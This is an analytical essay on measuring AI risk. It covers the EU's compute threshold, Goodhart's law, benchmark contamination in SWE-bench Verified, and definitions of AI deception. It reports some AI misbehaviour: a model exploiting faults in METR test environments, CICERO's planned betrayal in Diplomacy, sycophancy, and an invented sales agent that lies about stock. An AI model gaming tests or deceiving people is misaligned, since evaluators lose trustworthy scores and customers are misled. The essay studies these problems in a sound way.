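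Compute is also easy to estimate, as the Llama example shows, and outsiders can check it. Companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without learning how the model works or what data it trains on. A developer trying to cheat might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same training methods generally produces a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous.

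Another advantage is that the duties fall on developers with money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. They assume a low rental price and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Even so, a well-funded start-up could easily afford $7 million, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations protects university researchers more than it protects young companies.

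These benefits depend on compute being related to danger. Heim and Koessler regard its connection with capability and risk as its most important feature, though perhaps also the most controversial. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found relating a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. People also tend to use it more widely, so its mistakes can do more harm.

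Each step between compute and risk weakens the connection. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are made up, but the real correlations are certainly imperfect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²², when performance jumped. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

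Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that it should not settle which safeguards a model needs. They argue that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, and that regulators should wait for a better measure before imposing heavy, final ones. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model. The results of that examination, including tests of dangerous abilities, should then determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

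Regulators in other fields already use a fixed test to decide which cases need closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. Exceeding that concentration is good evidence that a site deserves a study, but it gives little guidance on how to clean the site up. Likewise, a compute figure can be valid enough to justify a closer look without being nearly valid enough to justify a ban.

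Some duties should not depend on compute. An employer can use a small model to discriminate against job applicants, and a developer can infringe copyright when training a model of any size. Heim and Koessler would have regulators address discrimination mainly where people use the model, and copyright through duties on every general-purpose model.

### When it pays to decide in advance

A legislature could avoid choosing a number by requiring developers of "highly capable" models to take "reasonable" care. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared these two ways of writing law in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, in Kaplow's sense, specifies what is allowed before people act, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard leaves much of that to be decided afterwards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, where a court decides what was excessive.

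Rules cost more to write, because someone has to find out in advance what the limit should be. Standards cost more to use, because drivers have to guess how a court will rule, and each court has to consider the question afresh. How often people will apply the law therefore matters a great deal. Let F be the extra cost of working out a rule in advance, n the number of times people will apply the law, and s and r the cost of each application under a standard and under a rule. Leaving aside any difference in how people behave, the rule is cheaper when

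$$n \times (s - r) > F$$

Suppose the research and consultation behind a compute threshold cost €5 million more than drafting a vague standard, and each application of the vague standard costs an extra €100,000 for lawyers and expert witnesses. The threshold then pays for itself after 50 applications.

Even if a law targets only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, everyone who trains a general-purpose model has to find out whether the law covers them. With a compute threshold, the developer of a small model can do so in minutes. Under a standard, it would need advice on whether a court might one day consider its model "highly capable", and it might skip the advice and guess.

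Kaplow also considered how people behave under each kind of law. If they can easily find out what the law requires, more of them will do so, and more will comply. This matters for AI because a developer commits most of its money before anyone can test the result.

He also separated the question of when to decide from that of how much detail to consider. A speed limit can vary with the weather and the type of vehicle, and a court applying a vague standard may consider only speed. The EU's line is therefore crude because it uses a single variable, not because it is a rule. A regulator could write a more complicated rule that also included the number of users or capability test results, both of which Heim and Koessler discuss. But such a rule would be harder to apply, and some of the information it requires would be available only after training or release.

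The EU combines the two approaches. A numerical threshold determines which models the extra duties cover, but the duties, such as mitigating systemic risks and ensuring adequate cybersecurity, leave much to later judgement. Kaplow's reasoning supports this division because few models exceed the threshold, they differ from one another, and nobody yet knows enough to write the right safeguards for all of them in advance.

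### Does the line have to mark a real boundary?

The 10²⁵ threshold is arbitrary, as any other number would be. A model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations is hardly safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵, yet only the developer of the larger model has to notify the Commission. A legal age of adulthood is arbitrary in the same way, because a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change when they turn eighteen.

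A regulator can justify a threshold that doesn't mark a natural boundary. It will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but the regulator can choose the threshold that minimizes the total harm from these errors. In the following invented example, the regulator expects 60 models above 10²⁴ operations, seven of them dangerous, and compares three possible thresholds. Each false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

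| | Line at 10²⁴ | Line at 10²⁵ | Line at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless models caught | 53 | 14 | 2 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 units | 53 | 34 | 82 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 units | 53 | 64 | 202 |

The middle line is best whenever a miss is between 4 and 39 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree considerably about the danger could still agree on the line. The exact figure is partly a matter of convenience, since a line at 1.2 × 10²⁵ would probably work about as well, but a round number is easier to remember.

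The best threshold also depends on the duties imposed on the models it covers. If those duties became ten times as expensive, a false alarm would cost ten times as much, and a miss would be only twice as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times as bad. The 10²⁶ threshold would then be the best of the three. Heim and Koessler conclude without this arithmetic that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. A threshold that makes sense for a duty to notify may therefore be much too low for a duty to stop training.

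The argument implies that a useful criticism of the 10²⁵ line would have to show that errors under a different line would do less harm. Pointing out that two models on either side of the line are almost identical doesn't show this. The argument doesn't establish that 10²⁵ is the right number, though. Heim and Koessler accept that the risk that goes with a given amount of compute is very uncertain, so a regulator filling in a real version of the table would have to guess many of the entries.

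### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Private parties also set tests, and the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft contains an incomplete one. The 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the agreement's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system.

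The clause had a target concept, a consequence and somebody to make the decision, but the definition didn't specify how to measure whether a system met it. It left open whether "most" work meant most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether the system had to do the work in real businesses or only do better on tests. Kaplow's frequency argument, which is about cost, may make this vagueness look sensible, since the parties expected to apply the definition only once. But OpenAI's control over a declaration it stood to gain from was a more serious problem than cost. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

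A 2023 agreement reportedly added the condition that OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from a press account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Judging whether systems have the *ability* to generate profits still requires a forecast, even if a sum of money sounds easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence, because a narrow product with enough customers could be just as profitable.

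In October 2025, the companies moved the final decision on AGI from OpenAI to an independent expert panel. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), once the panel verified AGI, the companies would stop sharing revenue and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't specify how its members would measure AGI.

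The same deal also included a compute threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to compute limits, which OpenAI described as far above the scale of the leading systems of the day. The companies therefore used a measurable quantity to limit Microsoft's models but relied on expert judgement to decide whether AGI had been reached.

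This arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from its wording that the clause no longer applies. Field (2026) infers the same in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* and adds that the expert panel no longer exists either.

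The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI now relies on calendar dates where it used to rely on a definition of AGI. Anyone can check the dates, and neither company can bring them forward by making an announcement. But dates don't measure what the technology can do. The original clause would have excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences, whereas the current terms run until 2032 whatever OpenAI builds.

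## How does a fixed test fail once decisions depend on it?

A benchmark or a compute threshold may work well when it is adopted but badly a few years later, once money and legal duties depend on the result. Both now depend on the EU's compute threshold. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

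A fixed test can fail because it was a poor proxy from the start, because conditions have changed since it was designed, or because someone has optimised for it. These failures need different repairs, so it helps to know which has happened. For example, keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder but doesn't fix a test that never measured the right thing.

### Scores that never measured the danger

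Many safety tests are poor proxies for safety even before anyone tries to beat them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. A pass rate leaves out how much harm each failure does and how often users make the tested request.

They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones, so it let through about three times as large a share of the sexual requests. But sexual requests were also about 42 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying gives roughly 7 failures in 100,000 queries for hateful content and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content,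 a ratio of about 130. (The paper's own table prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The review also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for known risks. A system could get a perfect score on such a benchmark and still pose dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### Four ways for a proxy to break

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people start to act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

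*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts anything whose M reaches a threshold.

In the regressional variant, selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If a company trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score, that version is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score.

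In the extremal variant, a relationship holds for ordinary scores but fails for extreme ones. Among ordinary chatbot answers, for example, longer ones may tend to be more helpful. If a developer trained a model to write the longest possible answers, it would soon produce text far longer than anything in the original data, and longer answers would no longer tend to be more helpful.

In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose honest models admit uncertainty more often than dishonest ones. A developer could train a model to add "I may be wrong" to every answer, which would improve its score on a test that counts such admissions without making it more honest.

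The adversarial variant requires someone who responds to the test and whose aims differ from the tester's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An AI company can likewise tailor a model to an evaluation. The model can also game the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by exploiting faults in METR's test environments.

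Only the adversarial variant needs an opponent. A score can be badly inflated even when everyone involved behaved honestly, though people often call any inflated score "gamed".

### Why a score of 3 is worth 1.5

The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each system has a true value G, and the test adds an error X that has nothing to do with G:

$$M = G + X$$

Suppose G and X both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system scores 3, how good should we expect it to be?

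G and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their expected values, given the score, must be equal. These values must also add up to 3, so each is 1.5, which means that on average half of a high score is luck.

If the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) differ, the true value accounts for a share of the score equal to its share of the total variance:

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2} \times m$$

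With a better test, whose error has a quarter of the variance, a score of 3 would imply an expected true value of 2.4.

In the original example, the true value of a system that scores 3 varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the chance that it is really 3 or more is under 2 per cent. A regulator who wanted a true value of 3 and set the pass mark at 3 would approve many systems that fall short. Picking the highest scorer is still better on average than picking any other system, even though its true value will usually be lower than its score.

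### When large errors are less rare

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible, but they are more likely in some real tests. A grading script may crash in a way that counts as a pass, or a model may find a loophole that lets it pass half the tasks at once. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are uncommon but not negligible.

In the invented example below, the true values are the same as before, but one test result in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

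| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value if 1 result in 100 is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

For a score of 3, the rare bad results hardly matter. A score of 6 would take both an outstanding system and a very lucky run if errors were normal, so a single bad result is a much likelier explanation. Somewhere above 4, a higher score becomes worse news about the system. (The example only imitates a heavy tail over this range. If the scores went on rising into the hundreds, the expected true value would slowly recover.)

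In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define four outcomes for the goal as the required score rises without limit. There is no Goodhart effect if the score remains informative and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation between score and goal fades among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak form, the expected goal never rises above some level short of the maximum. In the strong form, it falls to its minimum.

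Normally distributed errors produce the benign form. A high score still indicates a good system, but scores become useless for ranking the very best systems. Earlier work had shown that the weak form occurs when the goal is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and that it gets worse as the errors' tail gets thicker.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop the assumption of independence. In their example, low true values tend to go with large errors, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to

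$$\frac{1}{m^{\,b-1}}$$

where m is the required score and a larger b means a thinner tail. If b is 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and if b is 4, to an eighth. A thinner tail is therefore worse here, which reverses the result for independent errors. With a thin tail, only a system with a very low true value can produce a large error, so a very high score points to a very bad system.

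Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this example by hand, so it shows that the strong form can occur but doesn't show that it is common. But a developer who neglects real safety work to prepare for a safety test creates the same kind of link, because the systems with the most inflated scores are then the ones that received the least real safety work.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break, and conclude that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their premise is convincing for tests, since someone who had seen only the first two rows of the table would have had no reason to expect the last two. Their claim that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation is harder to accept, because whether the strong form occurs depends on how errors relate to the goal,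 and nobody knows that for most real tests.

### Why the compute threshold drifts

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can stop identifying the most advanced models, which the Act is aimed at, even if nobody tries to avoid it. The threshold is fixed, but which models count as the most advanced changes over time, and so does the relationship between training compute and capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined these changes in an article written with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google DeepMind trains models of this kind, so it has an interest in the rules. When the Act was being drafted, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more pre-training reliably gave a better model. Since then, developers have come to rely on methods that add much more capability per operation.

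Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, is the clearest case. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of hard science questions, and o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The EU's count gives operations in both kinds of training equal weight.

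Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. According to Epoch AI, most policies count only the student's own training, so a student can stay under a threshold that its teacher exceeded.

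Developers also use models to write training text. This synthetic data took up about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts generating synthetic data, but some newer uses of models are harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers, for instance, had models generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, from better algorithms and cheaper computing together. Epoch AI points out that regulators could account for better pre-training algorithms by updating the threshold from time to time. The other changes are harder to correct for, because nobody yet knows how much each kind of computation contributes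 or how they interact.

Ord is mainly concerned with inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. A model that thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best, can do better without any further training. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective training} = \text{pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{extra inference}$$

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. If its users spend 10,000 times the usual inference on a task, that adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model performs roughly as if it had been trained with 10²⁷ operations. By the same rule, about 27 times the usual inference would be enough to match a model at the EU's threshold. Ord adds that many inference methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation, and that they help much more with mathematics and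 programming than with some other tasks. The formula therefore shows roughly how large the problem could be, but it is not much use for rating an actual model.

If a regulator included inference in the threshold, the same model would be above it for some customers and below it for others, depending on how they use it. Ord considers adding a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but accepts that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

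*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and notes that the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

### Should the EU move its line?

Strong models can fall below the EU's threshold, and more and more models that are no longer exceptional exceed it because the computing needed to reach it keeps getting cheaper. The threshold therefore produces both kinds of error more often than it used to. Raising it would reduce the false alarms but exempt more models that are capable for reasons other than training compute, and lowering it would do the reverse.

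The public dispute has mostly been about false alarms. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief EU countries the following month on plans to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note that MLex had seen. The same list gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though that work might have helped with models that the compute threshold misses.

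By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it in the coming months, whereas Erben and colleagues had suggested targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced. The EU then passed its Omnibus law, which postponed other parts of the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, the law didn't change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk.

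The Commission's new powers thus took effect with the old 10²⁵ threshold in place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published in September, lists the threshold as still in force and notes that it doesn't cover inference.

Waiting to change the threshold is defensible. Companies have planned around 10²⁵, and a regulator that changes the number just as enforcement begins loses much of the predictability that justified having one. But waiting also means that the Commission spends staff time examining models needlessly when it could be examining more dangerous ones.

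### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability, lasted eighteen months before its creators retired it. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. The fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks.

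OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark, SWE-bench, made models look worse than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original tasks. They rejected 68.3 per cent, mostly because the bug report was too vague or the tests would fail a correct fix. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks, and GPT-4o's score rose from 16 to 33.2 per cent. The company used the new benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy in its safety framework. Even then, it warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the projects were public.

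Other companies adopted the benchmark and routinely reported their scores when announcing new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, but it had risen by only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so any fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description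 left out.

These percentages apply only to the 138 tasks that o3 found hard, but 59.4 per cent of those is 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of all 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the benchmark's error rate. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the record.

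Some models did know parts of the answers beforehand. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

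The benchmark had flawed tests from the start, but contamination probably grew as developers trained on more public code. The audit doesn't show that any company deliberately trained on the answers, and it doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks, and it stopped reporting results. OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its evidence also counted against its own models.

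OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it lasted no longer. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated review with human checks classified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and software engineers put the number at 249. This time, some of the faults made tasks too easy, because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. A model that solved all 531 sound tasks and no others would score 73 per cent, so the record of 80.3 per cent must include more than 50 passes on tasks that the review classified as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

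### What the defences cost

The obvious defence against contamination is to keep test items hidden. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although it admits this takes a lot of resources. Password-protecting the tasks takes fewer resources, as does marking them with a distinctive string of text so that developers can filter them out of their training data.

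Keeping a test secret makes its results harder to check. Outsiders can't rerun the test on an older model or discover flaws such as a task that demands an arbitrary function name, so they have to rely on whoever holds the questions to be competent and honest. The regulator also loses part of the predictability it gained by fixing the test, because a company can no longer run it on its own model to learn whether the model will pass. Publishing the topics, the scoring rule and some sample questions would restore some of that predictability.

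Rotation, or regularly replacing the test questions, limits how long a leaked question remains useful. But if this year's models score higher than last year's, the new questions may just be easier. The usual remedy is to run some of the same models on both sets of questions and work out how the scores correspond. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it upgraded the software it used to run SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same, so Epoch AI retested key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

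Some changes are less disruptive. Companies have reported SWE-bench Verified scores based on 477, 489 or all 500 tasks, because some left out tasks that didn't run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. For one model it checked, the difference was 0.1 points.

Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, averaging four tests would cut the variance of the error to a quarter, so an average score of 3 would imply a true value of 2.4 instead of 1.5. It also helps to choose a model with one test and report its score on another, since a model that got lucky on the first is no more likely than any other to get lucky on the second. But SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both took tasks from the history of existing software projects and had some of the same faults, so averaging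 their scores would not have removed the errors those faults caused. When measures disagree, someone also has to decide how to weight them, and two regulators who choose different weights can rank the same models differently.

Scheduled revision is the main defence against drift. It deliberately interrupts the series of comparable scores, on a date known in advance. A regulator that promised to review its threshold every year by a published method would be more predictable than one that didn't tell companies when or how it would do so. But a schedule can be too slow, especially if nobody can foresee when a proxy will stop working, so it makes sense to allow an early review when there are warning signs, such as a growing gap between scores on the official test and scores on a fresh one.

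Sometimes the conditions of the test need revising more than the number does. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a model can do in a single call, and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. Otherwise a model could pass a test with little reasoning and then be sold with much more. This works only where the developer controls how the model runs, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with as much reasoning as they like.

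### Is a gamed test better than none?

A test can still be useful after it has been gamed. SWE-bench Verified could no longer rank the leading models, but it could surely still distinguish a model that scores 80 per cent from one that scores 30. Compute can also remain a useful first filter if the most advanced capabilities keep appearing where developers spend the most on computing, as Epoch AI expects.

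Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A test used to flag eight of them, but developers have learned to game it, and now it flags only three, along with 10 harmless ones. Inspectors who examine these 13 models will find three dangerous ones, compared with an average of 1.3 if they picked 13 at random, so the gamed test is still more than twice as good as chance.

Suppose that, before the test existed, every model got a brief check that caught half of the dangerous ones. If the regulator drops this check for models that the test doesn't flag, inspectors will find three dangerous models instead of five. Using the test this way is worse than having no test, because the regulator treats a pass as proof of safety.

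Whether to keep a gamed test therefore depends largely on what people do with a good result. Companies want low scores on tests of danger, so gaming pushes those scores down, and a high score remains good evidence of danger. When companies advertise their scores on tests of ability, gaming pushes the scores up, and a low score is more trustworthy than a high one. A regulator can still use a gamed danger test to decide which models to investigate, as long as it doesn't use the test to decide which ones to leave alone. By the same reasoning, falling short of 10²⁵ operations, as DeepSeek-R1 did, is only a weak reason to leave a model alone.

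## Can a more exact definition replace the vague one?

Keeping a test secret or revising it every year helps only if people know what the test is supposed to measure. For a word like "deceptive", they often don't. Explication is a method for such cases, and Carnap explained it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

### From "warm" to temperature

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the method begins with examples and rough explanations that make clear which use of a word needs sharpening, and for what purpose. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact definition of "true" as people apply it to sentences. He left out the sense in "true friend", which would have needed its own definition.

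One then proposes a replacement and judges it by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over its intended uses. It should be exact, ideally with a place in a well-defined system of concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant mainly that it helps people formulate general laws or connects with established theories. It should also be simple, though simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that do well on the other three criteria.

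People first sorted things into warm and not warm, then compared them as warmer or less warm, and finally assigned them numerical temperatures, such as 25 degrees Celsius. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels much colder than a wooden one, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists accept this mismatch because temperature is far more exact than the feeling of warmth and appears in laws about how gases expand and how heat flows.

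In everyday speech, "fish" used to include whales. Biologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, and Carnap used the Latin word "piscis" for it. We can infer much more about how an animal breathes and reproduces from knowing that it belongs to the narrower class than from knowing that it lives in the sea and has fins. This example goes further than temperature because the new concept excludes an animal that people had considered a clear case of a fish.

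All four criteria are matters of degree, and improving a definition on one can make it worse on another. Carnap's method therefore produces a definition that serves a stated purpose better than the alternatives, never the one correct definition.

### Three candidates for "deception"

In ordinary speech, to deceive someone is to give them a false belief intentionally. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that people can mislead by accident but deceive only on purpose. Some cases fit this definition less neatly. A person can deceive someone by sustaining a false belief they would otherwise have dropped, or without saying a word, as when Jude hides the last chocolate bar so that Jessica will think there is none left.

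The word "intentionally" is hard to apply to AI systems because researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Carnap's first step also requires a purpose. Suppose a company wants to know whether its training methods produce chatbots that deceive customers, so it can change the training if they do. The company cares whether customers form false beliefs and what causes them, but it has no interest in blaming the chatbot.

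In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception by behaviour, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They deliberately leave out the system's beliefs and goals, because it is controversial whether AI systems have any and because users can be harmed either way. For managing risk, they look for regular patterns of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human.

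The survey's best example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta tried to make it largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that England had been fooled and the attack could begin. The plan came before the promise, so a slip or a change of mind can't explain it. But the definition also covers sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it) and the repetition of popular myths. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, also defines deception without reference to intentions, but it requires that the false belief lead the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system.

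Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues keep intention in the definition but explain it through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition as three conditions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the first agent doesn't believe it. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to a different policy once that outcome was certain anyway.

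They illustrate this with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which, and chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the move but not the strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent does best by attacking only a weak signaller.

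In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller that defends gets 2 points, whereas retreating would bring an attack and leave it with 1. All three conditions hold when it is weak:

- The opponent has a false belief. It holds back as if it had seen a strong signaller, and would have attacked on seeing a weak one.
- The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it had observed about itself.
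- The signaller intends to prevent the attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would switch to the honest move.

In a September preprint, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to inferring deception from output alone. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to write that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it would write that it will make the trade and cover it up, though nothing in the program favours misleading anybody.

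Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from someone else. The preprint then describes four mistakes that a researcher has to rule out. The first is taking a model's later account of its reasons as proof that it had those reasons at the time (deferred commitment). The second is assuming that a false answer was the one the model ranked highest. A model scores the possible next words, and software then usually picks one partly at random, so the model may have ranked the truth higher (selection misattribution). The third is assuming that a model preferred a falsehood because of some advantage in misleading someone, when the reasons may be unrelated (utility misattribution). The fourth is crediting the model with inventing a deceptive strategy that the prompt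 or the training data may have supplied (emergence misattribution).

### A sales agent that says "only two left"

In an invented case, an online shop trains a chat agent by rewarding it for revenue. The agent can read the stock record, which shows 340 tents. When a customer hesitates over one, the agent says only two are left, and the customer buys it.

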